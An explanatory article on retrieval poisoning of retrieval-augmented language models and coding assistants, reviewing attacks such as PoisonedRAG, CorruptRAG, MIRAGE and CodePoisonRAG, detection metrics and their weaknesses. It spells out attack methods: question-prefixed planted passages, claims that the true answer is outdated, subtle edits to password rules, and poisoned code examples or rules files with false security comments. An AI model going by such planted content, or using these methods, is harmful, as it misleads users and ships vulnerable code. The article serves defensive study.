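# Retrieval poisoning in retrieval-augmented language models: detecting injected and subtly weakened content

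## What a retrieval-augmented model reads, and who can change it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after receiving passages fetched from a document collection. Without retrieval, the model has only the knowledge stored in its parameters during training, which stops at the date when its developers gathered the training data. RAG lets a company use a model with its own manuals, or with a page that changed this morning, without retraining the model. Many company chatbots work this way, as do search engines that write out an answer and coding assistants that look up documentation.

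The method also gives whoever writes the documents some control over the answers. Retrieval poisoning means adding or altering documents in the collection so that the model gives answers the attacker wants. The attacker needs no access to the model or to what the user types. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central problem of the field.

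### From the question to the answer

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant "How should passwords be stored?" and the assistant draws on a set of secure-coding rules. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built an assistant like this in *Trustworthy RAG* to test a detector of poisoned documents. Its settings are ordinary enough to serve as a step-by-step example.

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts every document in the corpus (the collection, or knowledge base) into passages of a fixed size. Giri and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) with an overlap of 50, so the second passage of a long document starts at token 463 and repeats the end of the first. The system then handles passages rather than whole documents, and on a long page the cut can separate a rule from the warning that qualifies it. That could hardly happen with their 40 rules, because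 each is a question followed by a short answer.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (384 of them in the smaller of the two models they used) arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector as well. The retriever, the component that looks for relevant passages, compares the question's vector with those of the passages, usually by cosine similarity:

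cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The retriever ranks the passages by this score and returns the best k of them, the top-k; here k was 5. Software places those five passages in the prompt next to the question, and the language model writes its answer from the whole. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, put the procedure into two lines:

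R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the corpus, Dᵢ one item in it, E the embedding model and σ the similarity function. F is the language model, P the standing instructions from the system's developer, and y the answer.

The function σ in the first line takes only two vectors, with no input for who wrote a passage, when they wrote it, or whether its advice is sound. A passage that recommends a broken way of storing passwords can score as high as one that recommends a good way, because both are about storing passwords. Giri and colleagues call this use of relevance as a proxy for truth the Security-Reliability Gap.

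Outdated pages can cause the same problem without an attacker. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation whose security advice many developers follow, now recommends the function Argon2id as the first choice for storing passwords. An outdated copy of OWASP's *Password Storage Cheat Sheet*, still online on a personal site, recommends the older function bcrypt unless there is a good reason not to use it. If a crawler collected both versions, the retriever would have two passages with the same title and subject but different advice, and the similarity score doesn't penalize older passages.

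The usual quality measures don't help much either. RAGAS and ARES, two frameworks for evaluating RAG systems, measure whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved passages. Giri and colleagues point out that a system scores well on these measures when it faithfully repeats a poisoned passage.

### Who can write to the corpus

The attacker in *Trustworthy RAG* can insert or modify documents but cannot access the model's weights, the user's prompt or the detector. Outsiders have the same kind of access to any system that takes in third-party, web or community content, and they can gain it in several ways.

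Editors of a public wiki can change a page directly, and their edit enters the corpus when the operator next copies the page. If another editor reverts the edit after that, the bad copy stays in the index until the following refresh. Contributors to open-source projects write documentation, code examples and comments, usually as proposals that a maintainer has to accept. Xu and colleagues list attacks that steer code generation through such material. Anyone with a website can publish a page without approval, and it can enter the corpus if a crawler collects it. Employees with write access to an internal wiki or a shared drive are a smaller group, but they write to the documents that an organisation has least reason to suspect. A newer route is through AI agents that save notes to a memory and retrieve them later. Xu and colleagues list several attacks that plant records there.

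The owner of a web page can only add a passage, which has to outscore the genuine passages on the same subject. Someone who can edit the genuine document has an easier task, because changing a few words hardly changes the passage's vector, so the altered version should rank about where the original did.

Either way, the change affects every user whose question retrieves the passage, until someone finds it and removes it from the index. Little research addresses stopping this at the source. Among the works that Xu and colleagues selected, 42 of the 64 on attacks cover ones that begin by poisoning the stored knowledge, while only 4 of the 56 on defences focus mainly on protecting that knowledge, by controlling what enters the corpus, recording its origin or repairing it. Experts chose most of these works from 552 eligible ones, so their choices affected the exact ratio, but they probably do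 not explain a gap of about ten to one.

### Poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection

Retrieval poisoning is easy to confuse with training-data poisoning because both involve planting documents. An attacker who poisons training data wants a developer to train on the planted text so that it changes the model's weights. Deleting the document afterwards doesn't undo that change. A retrieved passage affects the model only while it is in the prompt, so an operator can keep it from affecting the next answer by removing it from the index.

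Some attacks on RAG systems work through training, including two that Tran and colleagues describe. In TrojanRAG, the attacker trains a retriever to fetch chosen passages whenever a question contains a trigger. In BALD, the attacker fine-tunes the language model to behave unsafely when a trigger appears in the retrieved text. Both require access to a component of the system, which a wiki editor does not have.

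Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions to the model inside content that it will process on a user's behalf. It overlaps with retrieval poisoning when an attacker plants the instructions in the corpus. A false claim planted there is only retrieval poisoning, while an instruction hidden in an e-mail that a user pastes in for a summary is only indirect prompt injection, because no retriever fetched it. Tran and colleagues similarly observe, from the attacker's side, that injected documents can serve as misleading evidence, as context that responds to a trigger, or as carriers of instructions.

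Xu and colleagues resolve the overlap between poisoning and the exploitation of retrieved context by classifying each attack at the point where it first acts, so a command planted in the corpus counts as poisoning. Under that rule, only one of their 64 attack works falls under the exploitation of retrieved context. The count is low because of the rule, so it isn't evidence that planted commands are rare.

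### One password rule, altered in four ways

A well-run site stores hashes, the outputs of a one-way function, instead of the passwords themselves. A thief who steals the database has to guess passwords and hash each guess until one matches, so the defender tries to make each guess use a lot of computing resources. *RFC 9106*, which defines Argon2, describes it as a memory-hard function with Argon2id as the primary variant. Requiring a lot of memory helps because thieves usually use graphics processors, which can run many guesses in parallel but have little memory for each.

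OWASP's rule is to use Argon2id with at least 19 MiB of memory, two iterations and a parallelism of 1. *Hashes, passwords, and MACs*, a programming guide, gives the same figures as the current baseline. But OWASP's cheat sheet lists five settings that it treats as equally strong, as *bcrypt scrypt and argon2 choosing the right password hashing algorithm* also points out. The settings range from 46 MiB with one iteration to 7 MiB with five, trading memory against computing time.

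An attacker who wants the assistant to give worse advice can alter this rule in four ways.

| Kind of alteration | What the attacker does to the password rule | What remains of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection | Adds an order, presented as a correction, to disregard the rule and use a fast, obsolete hash | All of it |
| Appended contradiction | Adds a statement that the need for a slow hash is a common misconception | All of it |
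| Entity swap | Changes "Argon2id" to "Argon2d", or 19 MiB to 9 MiB | All but one name or number |
| Weakened guidance | Turns "use" into "consider", or exempts internal tools | The subject and most of the wording, but the rule demands less |

Instruction injection is planted text that contains an instruction, addressed to the model or the reader, to override the genuine content. An appended contradiction is a planted statement of the opposite of the genuine rule, with no instruction to override it, so the passage contains two incompatible statements. Both attacks leave the genuine rule in place, so a detector can compare the added text with it.

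An entity swap replaces a name, number or identifier and leaves the rest unchanged. Changing Argon2id to Argon2d, for example, removes one letter. Argon2d is a real variant of the same function, but it reads memory in an order that depends on the password, which leaves it open to side-channel attacks (which infer a secret from traces such as timing or memory use). The altered sentence still looks like competent advice, and a reader would have to know how the variants differ to notice the problem.

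Weakened guidance is genuine advice edited to be less strict, through softer wording, an added exception, a lower threshold or a deleted warning. Giri and colleagues tested a narrower version, limited to misleading qualifiers and hedges, which they called "subtle manipulation". The category overlaps with entity swaps, since cutting 19 MiB to 9 MiB is both. But a swap that points the developer to the wrong entry in a catalogue, such as the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), may not weaken the guidance at all. The CWE is MITRE's list of software weakness types, which many secure-coding rules cite by number.

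Numbers are hard to use as evidence of tampering. An attacker could combine the 7 MiB from one OWASP setting with the two iterations from another. The result would be weaker than any of OWASP's five settings, yet every figure in it would appear in OWASP's own sheet. Genuine guidance also changes over time. *Align default values to OWASP recommended* (firaja, 2022), an October 2022 request to a software project on GitHub, listed OWASP's minimum for Argon2id as 15 MiB. The minimum has since risen to 19 MiB. A detector that flagged every changed number would have flagged this increase, and an attacker who changed the figure back to 15 MiB would be restoring one that was once official.

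### Counting attacks and detections

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions that the system answers the way the attacker wanted. PoisonedRAG, the best-known demonstration of retrieval poisoning, reached an ASR of roughly 90% by planting five passages per targeted question in a corpus of millions.

Detection is a separate matter, and precision and recall measure it. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned; recall is the share of poisoned items that are flagged. Giri and colleagues ran 50 questions against a clean corpus and the same 50 against a corpus in which they had altered 30% of the documents, which makes 15 poisoned samples in 100. For appended contradictions on a set of general-knowledge questions, their reported percentages correspond to these counts:

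| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (15) | 8 | 7 |
| Clean (85) | 1 | 84 |

The detector raised nine alarms, eight of them correct, for a precision of 88.9%. It caught 8 of 15 poisoned samples, a recall of 53.3%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 66.7%. The recall estimate is imprecise because there were only 15 poisoned samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 75%. It may also be slightly low, because a sample counted as poisoned whenever its source document had been altered, even if the retriever never fetched that document.

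A detector with 53% recall misses 47% of poisoned passages, but the attack success rate (ASR) may be lower or higher than 47%. The model may ignore a poisoned passage that the detector missed and answer from the four others in the prompt. It may also follow a flagged passage if the flag only produces a warning. Giri and colleagues measured only detection, not how often the altered rules would have changed an answer.

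Accuracy, the share of all samples classified correctly, was 92% in this test, even though the detector caught only about half of the poisoned samples. A detector that never raises an alarm would score 85%, because 85 of the 100 samples were clean. On entity swaps, the tested detector also scored 85% and caught none of the 15 poisoned samples.

Poisoned documents should be much rarer in real use than 15 in 100, and precision would then suffer too. Suppose one question in 10,000 draws on a poisoned document, and the detector still raises one false alarm per 85 clean samples. Over 10,000 questions, it would raise about 118 false alarms and have roughly a one in two chance of catching the poisoned case. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. The false alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, and the true rate could be several times lower or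 higher. Even at a tenth of the estimated rate, though, false alarms would outnumber real ones by more than ten to one.

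## How a planted document gets retrieved and believed

A planted passage has no effect unless the retriever fetches it and the model bases its answer on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) turned these two steps into conditions that an attacker can write the text to meet. Later attacks mostly keep this scheme, but researchers have since disagreed about how well it works in a realistic system.

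### Two conditions on one text

Let q be the question the attacker picked, a be the false answer they want, and p be the planted text. As before, R returns the top-k passages, D is the corpus, F is the language model, and P is the model's standing instructions.

Retrieval condition: p ∈ R(q, D ∪ {p})

Generation condition: F(q, {p}, P) = a

The retrieval condition holds if p ranks among the k best passages for q once it is in the corpus. The generation condition holds if the model answers a when p is the only passage in its prompt. In real use, p shares the prompt with other passages, so the generation condition only approximates what the attack needs. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that produces the false answer on its own is more likely to produce it alongside other passages. That is plausible, but a text can meet this condition and still fail to produce the false answer when the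 prompt also contains four genuine passages.

The two conditions can also conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build the planted document p by joining two pieces of text, p = s ⊕ i, where s gets the document retrieved and i leads the model to the attacker's answer.

The attacker writes i first. A language model (GPT-4 in the tests) receives the question and the false answer and writes a passage of about 30 words from which that answer follows. The attacker then gives a model the passage as its only context and asks the question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, the attacker generates another passage. Producing a passage that worked took between one and three attempts on average.

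The choice of s depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who cannot inspect or query the retriever uses the question itself, word for word. One who has the retriever's parameters can start from the question and swap words to raise the similarity further, but this gained little because the question alone already ranks so well. Both pieces are ordinary language, so the text is also hard to spot with the statistical filters covered in a later section.

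Zou and colleagues checked that both pieces matter by planting texts that met only one condition. On Natural Questions, a set of search questions answered from Wikipedia, they first planted the bare question. The retriever fetched every copy, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time. A text optimised only to force the answer never reached the top five, and the model gave the false answer 2% of the time. When they planted the false passage without the question in front, about half the copies entered the top five, and the model gave the false answer 69% of the time. With both pieces, the rate was 97%. On HotpotQA, another question set, the false passage alone reached 100%, presumably because it repeated enough of the question's subject to rank well without the question in front.

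### What the 90% figure measures

Zou and colleagues ran their main test on three corpora: 2.7 million texts for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million web texts for MS-MARCO. They picked 100 questions from each, planted five texts per question and retrieved the top five. Across eight language models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2, the attack success rate ranged from 88% to 99% for an attacker with no access to the retriever. These models are now old, so the result is best read as a 2024 finding about the method.

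The size of the corpus offered almost no protection. When Zou and colleagues ran the same questions on a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack success rate was still 94% or more. Extra passages about other subjects score poorly on the question, so they leave the top five results unchanged.

The number of planted texts matters much more. When the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five texts, the planted texts filled between 89% and 100% of the places, so the model received very little genuine evidence, and often none. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five passages, genuine ones filled the remaining places and the ASR fell. It also fell, to between 73% and 87%, in two more elaborate RAG designs that assess the passages they retrieve. Against an agent that writes its own queries and searches in several steps, the ASR was 72%, 58% and 52% on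 the three question sets. The attacker's copy of the question probably matched the agent's queries less well.

The scoring method makes the figure less informative about advice. Zou and colleagues chose questions with short factual answers and counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. They found similar rates when they read the responses themselves, so this method works for a wrong name or date. It wouldn't work for the password rule, where a poisoned passage might lead an assistant to suggest that developers "consider" Argon2id, because that response contains no false string to match. Attacks on code generation, the subject of the next section, need other measures for the same reason.

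### One text that disputes the true answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that an attacker can't count on outnumbering the genuine evidence, because each insertion takes effort and adds to the risk of discovery. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five passages that an unpoisoned system retrieved for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions. For most questions, fewer than three passages supported the right answer, so five planted texts would easily outnumber them.

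With only one planted text per question, PoisonedRAG's attack success rate on Natural Questions was between 52% and 69%, depending on the model, even though the retriever fetched that text 99% of the time. The text stated the false answer clearly but contained nothing to make the model choose that answer over the one in the neighbouring passages.

Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG attack plants a text that gives the model a reason to believe the false answer. The text starts with the question, then describes the true answer as outdated and presents the false one as the latest finding. This exploits language models' tendency to trust recent information. On the same questions and models, one such text reached an attack success rate of 85% to 97%. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference.

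Zhang and colleagues also tried adding more correct knowledge to the context as a defence, but it helped little against CorruptRAG. The success rate of PoisonedRAG, again with one planted text, fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. This is probably because each additional correct passage repeats an answer that CorruptRAG's planted text already describes as out of date.

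Security advice suits this approach unusually well because it does go out of date, as OWASP's password rule has. If a passage describes another change, a model cannot verify it from the passage alone.

CorruptRAG requires more of the attacker in one respect, since they must know the true answer to dispute it, but they can usually get it by asking the system the question beforehand. Anyone who compares passages can also easily spot the planted text, because it openly contradicts the genuine ones. An attacker could avoid this only by removing the contradiction, which is what makes a single text so effective.

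### Poisoning without knowing the question

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG both copy the question into the planted text, so the attacker has to predict what users will type. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its attacker starts from a genuine document, such as a medical guideline, and wants to change what the system tells users about it.

A language model first lists the factual claims in the document. For each claim to be altered, it writes questions that six kinds of reader might ask, from a novice with a broad query to an analyst looking for one detail. These stand in for the real questions, which the attacker never sees. The model then rewrites the document, changing those claims but keeping the tone and structure, and works some of the invented questions into the prose as ordinary clauses.

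The last stage consists of up to 20 rounds of revision. Each draft is scored on its similarity to the invented questions and on how often a substitute model gives the false answer when given both the genuine document and the altered one. A language model compares the best draft with the worst, writes a critique and revises accordingly.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on biomedical literature (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and accounts of recent events (TiEBe). They chose long documents because a false claim in a short one has little surrounding text to compete with. In each of 1,000 trials per corpus, they added one altered document and left the original in place. The user questions came from the datasets, and the attack had not used them.

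Their ASR evidently covers only trials in which the retriever fetched the altered document, since they leave it undefined where that never happened. The last column shows ASR multiplied by the retrieval rate, which is the share of all questions on which the attack worked.

| Corpus | What the attacker altered | Retrieved in top five | False answer when retrieved | False answer, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
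| BioASQ | One claim | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59% |
| FinQA | One claim | 99.7% | 95.8% | 96% |
| TiEBe | One claim | 100% | 74.8% | 75% |
| BioASQ | Claims across the document | 40.2% | 46.8% | 19% |
| FinQA | Claims across the document | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17% |
| TiEBe | Claims across the document | 89.7% | 17.5% | 16% |

An attacker who wants to change a single claim can often succeed without seeing a user's question. PoisonedRAG, adapted to use the same invented questions, misled the system on 39%, 83% and 54% of questions in the three corpora. When the goal was to falsify a whole document at once, the attack worked on fewer than one question in five.

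Here too, improving one condition weakened the other. When Chen and colleagues added the score for misleading the model to their revision stage, the retrieval rate on BioASQ dropped from 80% to 76%, while the ASR among retrieved documents rose from 61% to 78%. Retrieving 20 passages instead of five had the opposite effect. The retriever fetched the altered document 95% of the time, but the extra genuine passages diluted it and the ASR fell to 63%. The product of the two rates stayed at about 60%, so an operator who raises k to bring in more genuine evidence may gain nothing.

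### Chunking, reranking and rewording

Zou and colleagues planted short texts that entered the index whole. Real systems usually split documents into chunks before indexing them, and an attacker doesn't know where the splits will fall. Many systems also use a reranker, a second model that processes the question together with each retrieved passage, scores the pair and keeps the best few. Reranking is slower than comparing vectors, so it runs only on passages the retriever has already picked.

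Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested whether earlier attacks survive these steps. The ranges below are for Natural Questions and cover six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. CRCP is Nie and colleagues' own attack.

| Attack | ASR with a retriever only | ASR with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 86–93% | 12–15% |
| RAG Paradox | 90–94% | 14–24% |
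| Joint-GCG | 90–96% | 28–33% |
| CRCP | 91–96% | 92–96% |

The older attacks nearly stopped working. With Qwen3-Max as the model, a system attacked with PoisonedRAG answered 58.1% of questions correctly, almost exactly the same as with a clean corpus.

Nie and colleagues blame the mismatch between the whole document, which the attacker optimises, and the passages, which the system scores. Splitting the document can leave the words that match the question in one passage and the false answer in the next. When PoisonedRAG documents were split into 128-character passages, the best passage kept a median of 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. Rerankers add a second obstacle because they score a passage higher if it answers the question by itself, which a fragment often doesn't.

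CRCP is designed to work despite document splitting and reranking. It builds the planted document from several self-contained passages, each of which matches the question and leads to the false answer. An optimiser then adjusts the wording to work with many possible passage sizes and cut points and to score highly with a reranker. The attacker needs a reranker similar in design to the target's, but Nie and colleagues report that a publicly trained one is good enough. The attack success rate was at least 88% on every question set and model they tried.

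The direction of this result is easier to trust than its size. A passage of 128 characters holds about 20 words, far less than the 512 tokens that Giri and colleagues used for their coding rules. At 512 characters, the largest size that Nie and colleagues tried, a PoisonedRAG text of 30 words plus a question would normally fit into one passage. Such a text repeats the question and then answers it, which a reranker should score highly, so an ASR of 12% to 15% is hard to explain. The paper's account of its own attack is also inconsistent. The discussion describes the reranker score as the most important component, but in the results table, removing the coherence score causes a larger drop (to 43%, against 56% without the reranker score).

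Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, reach a similar conclusion about the older attacks but propose a different remedy. They argue that earlier tests used documents too short for chunking to matter, and point out that users rarely phrase a question exactly as the attacker expects. The older attacks were already weaker in their system, and rewording the questions weakened them by a further 40–50%.

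Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write the planted texts instead of refining each one separately. The model produces a draft and receives a reward based on how similar the draft is to the question, whether a substitute model given the draft produces the false answer, whether both results hold for reworded questions, and how fluent the draft is. To prepare for chunking, the training procedure cuts each draft at a random point and rewards the more effective half, so the model learns to write texts in which at least one piece still works after a cut. The finished texts have at most 40 tokens, and the attacker hides one in an otherwise ordinary document.

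Confundo's attack success rate was 88% on questions about the Harry Potter books, with 128-token passages and Llama3-8b generating the answers. AuthChain, the best of the older attacks, reached 54%. Hu and colleagues then paraphrased text inside the system, a common defence meant to break up wording that an attacker has tuned.

| What the system paraphrases | Confundo's ASR with Llama3-8b |
|---|---|
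| Nothing | 88% |
| The user's question | 81% |
| The retrieved passages | 76% |
| Both | 73% |

Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps the claim, so it helps only where an attack depends on particular words, and most of Confundo's effect evidently does not. A good part of this robustness comes from Confundo's training for chunking and rewording. A version without that training scored 59% even in the undefended system.

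The two studies disagree about reranking. Hu and colleagues found that it lowered Confundo's attack success rate from 88% to 78% and did not change AuthChain's, and they concluded that its effect is limited. Nie and colleagues found that chunking and reranking together nearly disabled the older attacks. Hu and colleagues' undefended system already chunked its documents, so chunking could explain much of the effect that Nie and colleagues report. The studies also used different rerankers and mostly different attacks. Each team was introducing a replacement for the older methods, which gave it a reason to show them at their weakest.

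The failures are little comfort to an operator. They show that a text written for one kind of system may not work in another, but within months of each other two teams had written texts that did.

### Editing a document that already ranks well

All of these attacks add new text to the corpus, and much of their design is for getting that text into the top-k. An attacker who can edit a genuine document needs very little of this, because the altered version should rank about where the original did.

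The definition of similarity shows why. Let d be the genuine passage and d′ the edited one, and scale all vectors to length 1, so that the cosine is simply the dot product. The edit changes the passage's score for a question q by

E(q) · (E(d′) − E(d))

The edit can change the passage's similarity score by at most |E(d′) − E(d)|, the distance between the original and edited passage vectors. The edited passage therefore stays in the top-k if that distance is smaller than the original's lead over the first passage outside the top-k. Changing "use" to "consider" in the password rule should move the vector very little.

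The bound holds for every question, so the attacker doesn't have to guess how users will phrase theirs. The edited passage should come up for nearly all the wordings that retrieved the original. Chunking doesn't interfere either, because a one-word edit shifts later chunk boundaries by a token or two at most. A reranker still receives a coherent passage that answers the question. MIRAGE, Confundo and CRCP achieve these properties through long optimisation, whereas an edited document mostly inherits them from the original.

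Editing an existing document also makes the generation condition easier to meet. CorruptRAG has to discredit the true answer because the genuine passage is still in the prompt. An edited document no longer contains the genuine wording, so nothing in the prompt contradicts the new version unless another passage states the original rule. Several passages may state a well-known rule, since programming guides repeat OWASP's figures.

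Instead, the attacker needs write access. Zou and colleagues cite what they call a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

The attack success rates reported for the five attacks don't apply to such edits. The bound guarantees a place in the top-k only if the passage's vector moves very little, and how far swapping a name or a number moves it depends on the embedding model. A passage that barely made the top-k could drop out. The language model may also have learned in training that Argon2id is the usual recommendation, and state the rule more firmly than the edited passage does. Tests with false names and dates don't measure how often a weakened rule carries through to the answer, so that needs separate tests.

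## Poisoned code examples and documentation in coding assistants

Researchers can test a coding assistant by asking it for a function and checking the code for a security flaw, without having to search for a specific false string. Such tests are closer to detecting subtly weakened guidance, because an insecure function often differs from a secure one by a single missing check.

### What a coding assistant reads

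Besides the developer's request, a coding assistant may read four kinds of text. Files from the project's repository show how the existing code works. Example functions show how other people solved a similar task. The assistant fetches them from a collection the operator built from public code, and researchers call using such examples retrieval-augmented code generation. Library documentation covers changes made after the model was trained. Project rules are standing instructions to the assistant that developers keep in a file in the repository. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads them from CLAUDE.md.

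Attackers can poison repository files, including the rules file, through an accepted contribution. They can poison example collections through any public repository, and documentation through shared registries that accept pages from strangers. The rules file is probably the most valuable target because the assistant loads it in every session, whatever the request, so a line planted there doesn't have to rank in the top-k to reach the model.

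Documentation can also reach an assistant without being ranked. An agent (an assistant that calls tools and edits files on its own) can request a page by name, and the registry returns whatever it has under that name.

A coding assistant's answer is already part of a program, and an agent saves it to disk without waiting for human review, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only after someone acts on it. The developer will probably check that the program works, and it usually will. For example, if poisoned advice leads the assistant to call Argon2id with too little memory, users can still register and log in, and ordinary tests still pass.

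Removing the poisoned passage from the index doesn't fix code that the assistant has already written from it. That code stays in the project and in any product the company has shipped with it. The assistant may also read it later as an example of how to write code for the project.

### One vulnerable function among thousands

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, tested what happens when vulnerable examples enter the collection. They used 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python from ReposVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities and their patches, so each function had a vulnerable and a fixed version. A short description of each function, written by a language model where the code had none, served as the developer's request. The clean collection contained all the fixed versions.

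In the main test, the attacker knows the request in advance, perhaps from a public list of planned features. The attacker uses their own embedding model to rank the vulnerable functions by how well they match the request, then adds the top one or several. The assistant retrieves a single example and writes the function, and a language model judges whether the result is vulnerable.

The table shows the percentage of vulnerable results with two retrievers. JINA compares embeddings, while BM25, an older method, counts shared words.

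| Model | JINA, no poison | JINA, one poisoned example | JINA, nine | BM25, no poison | BM25, one poisoned example | BM25, nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 42 | 47 | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| Llama-3 | 18 | 34 | 37 | 22 | 28 | 33 |
| CodeLlama | 29 | 48 | 53 | 27 | 33 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 25 | 44 | 50 | 28 | 33 | 35 |

With JINA, one poisoned example raised the share of CodeLlama's functions that were vulnerable from 29% with a clean collection to 48%, an increase of 19 percentage points. The other three models started lower and rose by 16 to 19 points. Adding eight more poisoned examples did little, since only one example could enter the prompt and the best match was already in the collection.

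JINA fetched the poisoned example for only 38% of requests. In a separate measurement, it ranked the right function first for 79% of requests. The 38% is about half of that, as one would expect if JINA barely distinguished a function from its unpatched version.

BM25 fetched the poisoned example for only 5% of requests because it found little relevant code at all. It ranked the right function first just 14% of the time. With a clean collection, the code that the models wrote with its help had a similarity to the correct solution of 0.16 to 0.24, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.60 to 0.77 with JINA.

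Some of the BM25 increases are also too large to come from poisoning alone. With nine poisoned examples, BM25 fetched one of them for 7% of requests. The other 93% of prompts should have been the same as before, and the models ran at temperature 0, which makes their output nearly repeatable. Poisoning could therefore have raised the vulnerable share by about 7 points at most. The reported increases are 11 points for Llama-3 and 10 for CodeLlama, so something else, perhaps an inconsistent judge, must account for part of them. The JINA increases are well below the equivalent limit.

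The judge was wrong for about one function in five when Lin and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own, with accuracy ranging from 72% to 84% depending on the language. They also ran it on the dataset's vulnerable and fixed versions, and the precision and recall they report imply that it called 12% to 19% of the fixed functions vulnerable. False alarms could therefore make up a good part of the 29% baseline. They matter less for the 19-point increase, because the same judge scored both conditions and random errors would make the measured increase smaller than the real one.

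Vulnerable examples led to vulnerable code more often for some weaknesses than for others. Lin and colleagues compared ten common weaknesses, using only requests for which the retriever had fetched a vulnerable example. Averaged over the four models, 79% of the results were vulnerable for cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes the user's browser send a request the user never intended. For missing checks on uploaded files, 36% were vulnerable. The programming language mattered less. Lin and colleagues single out C++ as the most exposed, but with JINA and known requests, the rates for all four languages were between 45% and 47%.

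Retrieving more examples did not weaken this attack, although it had weakened PoisonedRAG. With five poisoned examples in the collection, going from one retrieved example to three raised the average share of vulnerable code with JINA from 46% to 49%. The five poisoned examples were still enough to fill all three places.

An attacker who can't predict the request needs to add far more material. In Lin and colleagues' version of this attack, the attacker groups the collection's functions by similarity and adds vulnerable counterparts of those nearest the centre of each group, hoping that requests will often match them. When the added functions equalled 20% of the collection, or about 2,400 functions, 36% of the code CodeLlama generated with JINA as the retriever was vulnerable. The attacker had to add about 9,600 functions for JINA to retrieve a vulnerable example for 35% of requests, while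 an attacker who knew the request achieved a slightly higher rate by adding one.

Many requests are easy to predict, though. Developers often ask for file downloads, database queries and login forms, so an attacker can prepare for those tasks without knowing who will ask.

### A flaw chosen in advance

*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) bases its attack on this. Lin and colleagues could only add vulnerabilities already found in real projects. The CodePoisonRAG attacker instead picks a common task, takes a secure function that performs it, and adds a flaw of their choice.

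The method treats a flaw as a path through the function. Untrusted input enters at a source, such as the file name in a download request, and ends at a sink, an operation where that input can do harm, such as opening a file. Secure code checks the input in between. In one published example, a function that serves log files checks that the requested name stays inside the log folder. The poisoned version replaces this check with a call that only strips spaces from the name. The function still serves log files, but a user can now request files from elsewhere on the server. In another example, the poisoned version of a C function that writes a log message no longer limits the message's length, so a long message overwrites neighbouring memory.

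The attacker then adds a comment claiming that the code has the missing protection, for instance that it validates every path. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but a language model processes them along with the code.

Gadey and colleagues made 85 poisoned functions in this way, 65 in Java and 20 in C, covering ten CWE classes. They added them to 12,053 fixed functions from ReposVul and report a poisoning ratio of 0.7% (85 of 12,138). Each poisoned function targets a different task, so this ratio mainly reflects how many tasks the researchers chose to test. For any given request, the attacker prepares only one poisoned function, or 0.008% of the collection.

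After a reranking step, the assistant put three examples in the prompt, and the poisoned function was among them for all 85 requests. The attack counted as successful if a judge model also found the chosen flaw in the assistant's code. It succeeded for 79 of the 85 requests (0.93) with Code Llama and for 68 (0.80) with each of Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. All three are small open-weight models, so these rates may not apply to the larger models behind commercial assistants. The assistant also had no defences in these tests. A later section covers the results against CodeGuarder, which adds security advice to the prompt.

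Gadey and colleagues repeated the test on Code Llama with parts of the attack removed:

| What the attacker added | Outputs with the chosen flaw, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Nothing harmful, only the secure counterparts | 25 |
| Flawed functions without the false comments | 77 |
| Flawed functions with the false comments | 79 |
| The same, with the developer's requests reworded | 78 |

Code Llama reproduced the flaw nearly as often without the false comments. It also produced the chosen flaw in 25 cases when the attacker had added nothing harmful, so the poison probably accounts for about 54 of the 79 successes.

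The attack was weakest on unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data and may run an attacker's code. Only five of ten attempts succeeded on each model, and Code Llama produced the same flaw three times out of ten when given secure examples. Ten attempts are too few to show much of an effect there.

The attack mostly didn't affect requests that the attacker hadn't planned for. On 50 tasks from another benchmark, a poisoned function entered the prompt in eight of them, and six of the resulting programs contained the flaw.

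The choice of judge again affects the results. On the same code from Qwen and with the same rules, GLM-5.1 found the chosen flaw in 80% of cases, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found it in all of them. Gadey and colleagues used GLM-5.1 for their main results and chose to report the lower figure.

Their comparison with Lin and colleagues is less careful. For four weaknesses that both teams tested on Code Llama, they report an average of 0.97 for their own attack and 0.67 for the older one, which they say often needs several poisoned examples per request. But the two teams used different requests and different judges, and a single example already produced most of the effect in the older test.

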